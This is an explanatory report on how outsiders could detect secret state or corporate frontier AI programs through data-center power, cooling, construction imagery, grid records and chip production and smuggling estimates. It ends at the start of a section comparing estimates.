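# What secret state and corporate AI programs can and cannot hide

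## What a secret AI program would have to hide

A secret AI program is an effort by a government or company to build advanced artificial intelligence while hiding the effort's existence, or some important fact about it, from outsiders. Intelligence agencies care about such programs because they want warning of a rival's progress. Arms control researchers care because states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check that others are doing the same.

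Most of the concern is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. That work requires buildings, chips, electricity, people and algorithms, and it produces a trained model. Hiding a building that draws as much power as a town is a different problem from hiding the file that contains the model, so any assessment of whether someone could build frontier AI in secret has to start with these components.

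### How developers build a frontier model

A developer first needs a data center, which is a building or campus that powers and cools tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized AI chips and links them closely enough to work on one problem together. Meanwhile, researchers choose the algorithms, meaning the model's design and the procedure by which it learns, and collect data such as text, images and computer code. They test their ideas on small models before committing to a big one, and these experiments also use a lot of computing capacity.

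The chips then work through the data for weeks or months in a training run, adjusting the billions of numbers that make up the model. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The finished model is a file that would fit on a few storage drives.

The developer can use this model internally, for example to write software or help with research, before releasing it. Releasing a model means giving customers access over the internet or publishing the model file. Some models, called internal-only, are never released. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the same kinds of chips as training and often happens in the same buildings.

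"Compute" can mean either the computing capacity a developer has or the number of calculations it uses for a model. The unit for calculations is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. A chip that does three times the work of an H100 counts as three.

Each chip in a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. If the cluster sustains 40% of that rate, a reasonable assumption for a large run, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) put the largest training runs of its day at about 10^25 FLOP, a thirtieth as much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI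 Development* (2025) gives the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 130 megawatts. That is IT power, the electricity used by the computers alone. Facility power also includes cooling and losses in the site's electrical equipment. If these add a quarter, the whole site draws a little over 160 megawatts.

Compute matters so much to outside observers because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that people can count chips and restrict who gets them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. It also reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for the past decade. If that trend continues, a program that stays at the frontier will keep getting bigger and harder to hide. But algorithms are also becoming more efficient, so a capability that took a giant cluster last year takes a smaller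 one this year. A program that aims only for a fixed, dangerous level of capability therefore gets easier to hide over time.

### Five things an outsider may want to know

"Did they manage to keep it secret?" is really several questions:

1. Existence: is there a program at all?
2. Place: where is it?
3. Size: how much compute does it have?
4. Purpose: what is it for?
5. Achievement: what can its models do?

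An observer can learn whether a program exists, where it is, how large it is and so on in almost any order, and may never learn some of these things.

A famous AI company could finish training a model in March and keep it for its own engineers until the autumn. Everyone would know that the company exists and builds AI. Analysts could make a fair estimate of its compute from planning documents and satellite images of its data centers. They would also know the general purpose of the sites, though perhaps not how the company divides its chips between training new models and serving customers. But the documents and images would not show what the new model can do, so the most capable system in the world could run at one of these sites for six months without outsiders knowing.

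A government could build a data center under a false description, with no public link to AI, so that outsiders don't know the program exists. An engineer who worked on it remotely, and never learned where the chips were, might then leave the country and describe what the model can do, how the team trained it and how many chips they had. Foreign analysts would then know that the program exists and something about its size, purpose and achievements, but they still couldn't locate the data center.

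Sales records and company accounts can show who owns AI chips without showing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them, but it traced only 15% to a specific facility. The gap overstates how hard chips are to find, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

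A data centre's purpose is hard to determine because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and a steady demand for power could also come from a cryptocurrency mine. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a probe clamped around a chip's power cables can tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, but an observer would have to find the site and get inside to use one. The paper explains that the training pattern is harder to pick out at the meter for a whole facility, and an outsider may not have access even to that meter.

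*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared work into two tasks. Inspectors would have to account for what happens inside the data centers they know about, and establish that nobody has data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that they don't know about. Both tasks are necessary because a country could open every known site to inspectors and still have another one, and a complete map of the world's data centers would not show what anyone was training in them.

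### Signatures and indicators

A signature is an observable trace that an activity leaves, such as heat, construction or purchases. Intelligence agencies often use the word more narrowly. *MASINT* (2022), a primer from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines a signature as a set of characteristics that distinguishes one item or event from another. In its example, a street bike and a beach cruiser look much alike to someone who has never seen either, but they differ in noise, weight, speed and heat.

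Even an easily visible trace is weak evidence of a secret AI program if many innocent things produce the same one. Plenty of buildings have cooling equipment on the roof. A rack of heavy-duty cooling towers beside a fairly small building is much more unusual, and gives an analyst a reason to look again.

An indicator is an observation that analysts agree beforehand to treat as evidence of a development they want warning of. Without a list of indicators, analysts tend to notice whatever fits what they already believe. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), a textbook based on some twenty-five years of warning work for the US government, distinguishes an indicator, which is a step that an adversary should or may take, from an indication, which is information that the adversary is actually taking it. For a secret AI program, the list might include a large order for chips through an unfamiliar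 buyer, or a group of well-known researchers who stop publishing at about the same time. The second example is an absence, which Grabo allows can be an indication.

The National Intelligence University (2024) reviewed the field and found that writers on intelligence warning largely agree that a good indicator should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. AI programs offer analysts many observable indicators, but most are not unique to secret programs, because almost everything such a program needs, from electrical transformers to software engineers, is also sought by a large and growing number of ordinary customers.

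### Warning time

Warning time is the interval between when outsiders recognize a program and when its result matters. Suppose a program takes thirty months to go from breaking ground to a model that changes something in the world. If outsiders recognize it for what it is in month twelve, they have eighteen months of warning.

Nuclear policy has a precedent for judging secrecy this way. Under a 1978 US law, officials deciding whether another country may reprocess nuclear fuel of American origin must give foremost consideration to "timely warning". *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) quotes the requirement that the United States learn of any diversion of material "well in advance of the time" at which the country could turn it into a bomb. The standard requires enough time to respond to a diversion, not a guarantee that diversion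 is impossible, although Greenberg concedes that its exact meaning is somewhat uncertain.

Detection time is different from warning time. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between the diversion of material and its discovery by inspectors. In the AI example, the twelve months before recognition correspond to detection time, and the eighteen months after it are the warning time. Even fast detection gives little warning if the remaining work takes only a few weeks. This could easily happen at a known company, where the chips are already running and a new project requires no construction.

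The start and end of the interval are both hard to date. A model may start to matter when the training run ends, when staff begin to use it or when the owner uses it against an opponent, and these points may be months apart. Grabo describes warning as a belief that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late, and says there is no warning until a policymaker has received it and knows it. An analyst's correct hunch in month four therefore does not count as warning if nobody with the power to act takes it seriously until month fourteen. The National Intelligence University describes a US military model in which the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes clearer. Leaders who insist on certainty use up their warning time getting it, but acting on every early sign will soon produce a record of false alarms.

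### The price of hiding

The operators of a secret AI program can suppress almost any signature if they are willing to give up enough, so it is more useful to ask how much they would have to give up than whether they could do it. A signature is hard to mask when removing it would make the program much slower, smaller or more expensive.

Some traces are easy to remove. For example, a developer can simply not announce a model. Hiding a data center on the seabed is much harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents (2026) is technically feasible there, but only under demanding conditions. Large runs currently need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. Moving the chips there therefore makes the project slower and more expensive, and observers might still detect the maintenance.

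The test measures the burden of hiding a program but does not predict who will accept it. A government that fears an attack on its data centers may accept a long delay that would ruin a company in a close commercial race. The burden also depends on the program's size. The equipment that cools 100 H100-equivalents looks like ordinary air conditioning, so there is hardly anything to mask. Even a trace that would be easy to remove can give a program away, because people are careless or never thought that anyone was looking.

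### Covert programs, secret content and silence

A covert program's very existence is secret, as well as its content. The United States distinguishes between secret content and secret existence in its "special access programs", which put the most sensitive military projects under extra secrecy rules. The Federation of American Scientists explains that officials may admit an acknowledged program exists while keeping its details secret, but the existence of an unacknowledged program is classified. For the most sensitive programs, the rules allow officials to notify only eight senior members of the congressional defense committees.

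An AI laboratory that a defense ministry openly funds but never discusses is an acknowledged program with secret content, and so, in effect, is the company with the unreleased model. Outsiders know that both exist and usually know where they are, so what remains to hide is what the work is for and what it has achieved. A covert program has to hide all five answers, and once people learn that it exists, they will look for the rest.

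Active concealment means deliberately trying to remove or disguise a site's signatures, while silence only means not announcing the site. A company is being silent if it builds a data center without a press release but files the usual permits and buys power from the local utility. Most of the chips that Epoch AI could not place are probably in such buildings, or in ones too small for its search, so their absence from the map is not evidence that anyone hid them.

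What outsiders can expect to find depends heavily on whether an owner is actively hiding a site or just staying silent about it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents and above are mostly detectable when nobody is trying to hide them. Against active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study using public information, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that active concealment has not been studied enough. A good record of finding silent sites is therefore weak evidence that observers could find sites whose owners were trying to hide them.

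The parts of a program differ in which of the five questions they can help an outsider answer:

| Part of the program | Examples of traces | Questions on which the traces can bear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings and cooling | Construction, heat, permits | Existence, place, size |
| Electricity | Grid connections, power use | Existence, place, size, purpose |
| Chips | Production, sales and customs records | Existence, place, size |
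| Staff | Hiring, leaks, interviews | Existence, place, size, purpose, achievement |
| Algorithms and data | Publications, code, data purchases | Existence, purpose, achievement |
| Trained models | Outputs, test results, copies of the file | Existence, purpose, achievement |

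## Electricity, cooling and construction

Computer chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A data center therefore has to bring in power and remove an equal amount of heat. At large sites, much of the equipment for both stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts estimating how much compute a building holds usually start with its cooling equipment.

### How much power the chips need

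The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example draw about 130 megawatts of IT power, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, which makes 169 megawatts for the whole site, enough for roughly 170,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for finding and sizing data centers assumes a multiplier of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, so a site with the same chips might draw between 156 and 182 megawatts, depending on the operator.

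Newer chips do more work per watt. If performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, it rises roughly 4.1-fold in three years. The same compute would then need about 32 megawatts of IT power and 41 megawatts for the whole site, about a quarter of the original figures. For a program with a fixed goal, better algorithms reduce the power needed even further.

The saving depends on getting the newest chips. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, a page in its online directory, lists a Virginia data center with 88,000 H100-equivalents on 82 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for a Chinese campus with slightly less compute. The table adds two more sites, from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

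| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Power per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 123,000 | 221 MW | 1.8 kW |
| Google Omaha, United States | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 kW |
| CoreWeave Chester, United States | 88,000 | 82 MW | 0.9 kW |
| Google Omaha, projected for the third quarter of 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.4 kW |

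Epoch AI usually estimates the number of chips at a site from its power, so these ratios depend on which chips it believes each site contains. If Epoch is right about the chips, a program running on Huawei's chips needs more than twice as much electricity and cooling as one running on recent American chips for the same compute. By keeping the best chips out of China, US export controls therefore also make a Chinese data center with a given amount of compute easier to detect.

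### From cleared land to a chip count

Most searches begin with a lead. Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, and a lead may be as vague as the name of a county. After the *New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including an Amazon and a Microsoft data center they came across while searching an Ohio business park for part of a Meta data center.

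Coarse satellite images are enough to detect land clearing. Images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have a resolution of only ten meters per pixel, but they are free and frequent, so an analyst can use past images to date the first earthworks to within days or weeks. Construction then follows a fairly fixed order, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sets out: foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, and finally cooling equipment and substations. A project typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Before the roof goes on, images of the foundations may show how many rows of computers the builder plans to install.

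Dated images can also be used to check companies' announcements. Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the data center's opening, first planned for the third quarter of 2025, was also delayed.

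A big hall with a flat white roof could be a data center or a warehouse, so analysts look at what surrounds it. Warehouses have trucks and loading bays along their sides. A data center has a substation nearby, which in the United States usually looks like a gray concrete lot with transformers and steel frames. In China, and in hot countries such as the Emirates, the substation is often indoors. A data center also has long rows of box-shaped backup diesel generators beside it.

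In the United States, a data center's owner normally needs an air pollution permit for its backup generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each provides. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but it is becoming a less reliable guide because some of the largest AI data centers install much less backup power than they would need to keep running.

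The third feature is cooling. Some sites have cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water and have a few fans several meters across. Others have air-cooled chillers, long boxes with many small fans on top. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that analysts want to know a site's power first, because compute and cost follow from it, and that they often have little besides the fans to estimate it from.

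Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. An analyst counts the units in a sharp image, ideally one with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

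The overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also give off. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used the model to calculate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed how much water the towers could handle, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions.

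The last step is to turn power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads for the rest of the equipment)

For many servers, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by a combined overhead of 1.74. A 1,000-watt chip therefore accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 megawatts of IT power would run about 57,000 such chips. The chips aren't visible from above, so the analysts usually infer the type from who owns the site and when it opened, allowing about three months between a chip's sale and its first use. For example, they assume that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

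### How far off the estimates can be

Cooling equipment can run at different settings, and according to manufacturers' data, a unit's true capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts. The errors Epoch AI has found are much smaller. In the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were 77% to 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had partly tuned the model to this reference data, so its errors at unfamiliar sites are probably larger. It judges that four out of five of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it estimates at 130 megawatts, that range is 93 to 182 megawatts.

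Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause large errors in power estimates. Analysts applied the cooling-tower model to a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get packed more densely.

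Several independent sources narrow the range. The group had six for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their estimates of each building's facility power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the group settled on 147.

Knowing a site's power exactly would still leave a wide range of possible compute. A hundred megawatts supports about 48,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency and 107,000 at that of the CoreWeave site in Virginia. An analyst who can't tell whose chips are inside could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the fans don't show how many racks are full. The method is better for ranking sites and noticing when one has doubled in size than for estimating a particular building's compute.

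### How much of the world's compute analysts have located

Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of all the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. The 15% in Koopmanschap and Barten's paper comes from this count. Epoch AI has since extended its search to other countries, and on December 3, 2026, it put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 79%.

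A small group using mostly public sources achieved a threefold rise in thirteen months, which suggests that many of the missing chips were in places where nobody had looked yet. Others are missing because the database mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI thinks sites under 100 megawatts, which attract less press, could add up to a significant share of AI compute.

A secret program would be harder to find this way, because the group's leads come largely from companies that want investors and customers to know what they are building, and from local governments that publish permits. A trained imagery analyst, writing in the Federation of American Scientists report, doubts that imagery is suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. The analyst considers it much better for following construction at a known location.

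### How small a site can be before it blends in

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how cooling equipment changes as a data center shrinks from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100, assuming about a kilowatt per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3% of the rest |
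| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of all floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings |

Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. At 10 megawatts the chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, and few ordinary buildings that small have a cooling tower. Some commercial buildings have compact towers on the roof, but a data center of this size needs tall arrays on the ground, which stand out unless the owner has put the chips in a much bigger building. At 1 megawatt the operator would use the same chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts the whole data center fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive features for an analyst to look for.

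One experiment supports this. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. They don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, so the perfect score could be based on a handful of buildings or on hundreds. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so recognition might fail at 4 megawatts or at 9. The 10-megawatt threshold is based mostly on the economics of cooling towers.

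Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary building in a thousand would produce a thousand false alarms in a search of a million buildings, and somebody would have to check them all to find a single hidden site. The Federation of American Scientists report describes automated searches of this kind as mostly conceptual so far. Ten megawatts is therefore best read as the size at which someone already looking at a data center could recognize it.

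The limit is also on power, so the amount of compute that fits under it will grow as chips become more efficient. If 10 megawatts runs 10,000 H100-equivalents today and compute per watt rises 1.6-fold a year, the same 10 megawatts would run about 41,000 in three years, with no more cooling towers.

Electricity records have the same problem with small data centers. A data center draws high, nearly constant power day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings falls in the evening. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories have loads like that too. So do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for an agency to check one by one.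 The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts was 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other American businesses use power on that scale.

### Horinger: a Chinese campus seen from above

Huawei is China's leading developer of AI chips, and its campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what the method can do in a country that publishes much less than the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the North zone had few or no cooling towers, while those in the South and West zones were crowded with them. AI servers can be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye ruled out the North zone and kept four finished buildings, whose cooling implied 286 megawatts of IT power.

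To tell which of the four buildings were running, the analysts looked for parked cars, water vapor above the cooling towers, and colored "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because a satellite camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart, and a turning blade moves in that time. By August 2026 three buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI puts their IT power at 170 megawatts and expects 216 once the fourth starts up, around the end of the year. The 216 is lower than the 286 estimated from cooling because the group scaled that estimate down to match local reports that about 76% of the racks in the area are in use, which satellite images could not have shown.

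Counting the chips also required information from the ground. Cottier and Bye combined the opening dates with estimates of Huawei's sales and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of the range is almost four times the bottom, even though the site's owner is known and analysts have photographed the site for years. The estimate is still precise enough for comparing the two countries' biggest sites, because even the top of the range is only about an eighth of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

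An observer with only satellite images could have known in 2023 that something large was coming, but would have had to wait until perhaps 2025 to recognize it as a likely AI site. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The first AI building was running by June 2025, twenty months later, and it took another fourteen months to reach 81,000 H100-equivalents. The three zones looked alike in the early images because only the cooling equipment distinguished the AI buildings from the others, and builders install that near the end.

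### The gas turbines in Memphis

Horinger took almost three years to reach its present size, but construction can go much faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began work on its Colossus data center in South Memphis in the spring of 2024. The site started operating that July with a reported capacity of 150 megawatts and a grid connection of only 8 megawatts, according to *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* in Data Center Dynamics. The company made up the difference with gas turbines, which it could bring in by truck without waiting for a new substation.

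In January 2025 xAI applied for permits for 15 permanent turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned a flight over the site, and photographs showed 35. Daylight pictures can't show whether a turbine is running, so the group also took thermal images. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat. Willison (2025) notes that the mayor of Memphis had claimed only 15 were in use.

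xAI's side argued that temporary turbines needed no permit for up to 364 days, while the Federation of American Scientists report calls them a clear violation. Whichever is right, the company did change course. After a new substation began to supply 150 megawatts, the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* announced that many of the turbines would go. In July 2025 the authorities approved 15, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

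The case is good evidence that heat can expose a false official account of what a site is doing, but weaker evidence about secret sites, because the group knew exactly where to fly and no one stopped it. A government that wanted to hide a data center could close the airspace above it. The images also showed nothing about what the computers were working on.

Generating power on site keeps a data center's electricity use out of the utility's records, but it puts large, hot machines next to the building. xAI did the same on a bigger scale across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* describes nearly 500 megawatts of turbines there, still on the trailers that delivered them. By the ratios above, they could power about 300,000 H100s. Journalists filmed the turbines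 with a thermal drone. In Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, they recall that the stacks looked like giant burning candles, but they still asked several experts to confirm how many turbines were running.

### Thermal satellites and grid records

A thermal satellite can do some of what the airplane did over Memphis, without anyone's permission. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 meters per pixel. The company says that heat from chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site are active. It launched another satellite in March 2026, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range around the clock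 because their chips run continuously.

Thermal images are mainly useful for showing whether a finished building is operating, which otherwise depends on an image happening to catch vapor or a moving fan. They could also help with air-cooled designs that have no visible plume. So far the public evidence consists mainly of the seller's own examples, and the Federation of American Scientists report still lists thermal imagery of data centers as a topic for future research. Another limit is that a bitcoin mine, the subject SatVu chose, gives off the same kind of heat as an AI data center.

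Grid records are more precise, and they can show how much power a site will get in the future. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a map that marked one 8-megawatt substation at the xAI site and a future one of 150 megawatts. Satellite images later showed a third substation about as large as the second, so an analyst could guess that xAI would get roughly another 150 megawatts. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts. Operators request power months or years before they switch on the chips, and they have little reason to understate the request because they will need the electricity.

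The drawback of relying on electricity records is that somebody has to share them. American utilities and grid operators publish a good deal about large new customers. A foreign agency can't expect the same from a state-owned utility that supplies a secret government program, so it would have to steal the data or look at the power lines from above.

### Sites under confidentiality agreements

American data centers often start out in some secrecy. In January 2026 the Dallas developer Applied Digital said it had broken ground on an AI campus called Delta Forge 1 in a southern state that it wouldn't name. Data Center International's *Applied Digital breaks ground on 430 MW ‘Delta Forge 1’ AI campus* lists what the company did disclose: 430 megawatts from the utility, 300 of them for the computers, and a planned opening in mid-2027. Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in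 secret location* quotes the chief executive, Wes Cummins, as saying "We're not trying to hide anything" and reports his claim that small towns needed time to prepare for national attention.

The site was near Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) traces the secrecy to December 2024, when state officials began signing confidentiality agreements under code names such as "Project Lightning". At least five state senators and every member of the local development board eventually signed. Residents heard rumors in late 2025 but couldn't get answers. Business Report's newsletter reported the company's plans in March 2026, according to its article *It’s official*. The state confirmed the plans in May, and Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital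 AI Factory Campus* named the parish and the utility.

The agreements held for about fifteen months, but for most of that time there was nothing to photograph. Site work began in January 2026, and the local press reported the location about two months later, more than a year before the planned opening. The agreements mainly protected the negotiation, by keeping residents from objecting until the deal was nearly done. That is a serious objection to them in a democracy, but they do little to hide a 300-megawatt construction site from a foreign government.

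Confidentiality agreements are also not a useful indicator of a secret AI program. Eric Bonds, a sociologist in Virginia, and a colleague found them in at least 25 of the 31 data center projects they surveyed in the state. Developers use them to bargain with several counties at once, and Cummins says his publicly traded company needs them to comply with insider trading rules. Several states are considering bans, and Pennsylvania's governor has forbidden the agencies he oversees from signing them for data centers. Elsewhere in Louisiana, West Feliciana Parish is getting a $10 billion data center without any confidentiality agreements. Its officials posted the land purchases, the power and water agreements and the full contract on the parish website.

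## Chip production, purchases and smuggling

A handful of companies make the world's AI chips, and analysts can estimate their output fairly well. They can then work out where the chips went and roughly estimate the most chips a secret program could have, even when nobody can find its building.

### A handful of suppliers

A chip factory prints copies of a chip's logic, the part that does the arithmetic, on discs of silicon called wafers. A packaging plant then joins the logic to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy. Few companies do this work, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory.

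These companies and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, are all publicly traded, so analysts can estimate output in more than one way. For example, they can divide Nvidia's data center revenue by the price of a chip, then check whether TSMC had enough packaging capacity for that many. A secret buyer may conceal its purchase, but the world total still includes those chips.

A secret chip factory would avoid this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier AI chips today, because the factories are too large and complex. If dangerous systems come to need much less compute, a smaller and less advanced factory might be enough. They expect it would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

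### Chips without a known owner

The accounting is a subtraction:

chips that could be hidden = chips produced − chips traced to owners

| Chips | Millions |
| --- | --- |
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China, but not to a company | 1.12 |
| Other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown ones | 3.36 |

The subtraction leaves about 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace most of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this rough guess as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

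This limit is loose. A million chips, each about as powerful as an H100, would roughly match the Colossus 2 data center if they were all in one place. The computers alone would need about a gigawatt of power.

The unaccounted chips are very unlikely to be in one place. Many probably belong to universities, start-ups and small cloud companies that nobody has tried to trace, and others will be in warehouses, in transit or broken. Anyone building a cluster from these chips would have to buy them from many owners and risk discovery each time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take more than 300 purchases of 300 chips each.

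But the true number of hidden chips could also be higher than a million. The remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so if analysts have underestimated world production by 5%, another million chips are untraced. The remainder also excludes chips that a company buys and secretly passes on, because they still count as traced.

### How many chips have reached China illegally

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how many chips can go unrecorded. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

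The group made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases made up almost nine-tenths of the compute. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips, had imported about 50,000 more chips (about 111,000 H100-equivalents) than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centers.

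Some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Super Micro indictment states that $510 million worth of servers reached China, without ruling out more. Other passages in it suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the servers in that case. It also applied a general discount, assuming that the reports were about 80% accurate.

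The analysts then scaled up the total to include smuggling that nobody had detected:

total smuggled = detected smuggling ÷ share of smuggling that gets detected

Their median guess for the detection rate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. If 100,000 H100-equivalents remain after the discounts, the total is 400,000 at 25%, 1 million at 10% and 125,000 at 80%. The 25% is partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, which is the largest source of uncertainty in this half of the calculation.

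The second estimate starts from the market inside China. Selling the banned chips isn't illegal there, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This produced a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

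The combined range looks more precise than it is. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either estimate (180,000 and 230,000) because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two. Averaging this way narrows the range even if the evidence is no better.

### A comparison with other estimates

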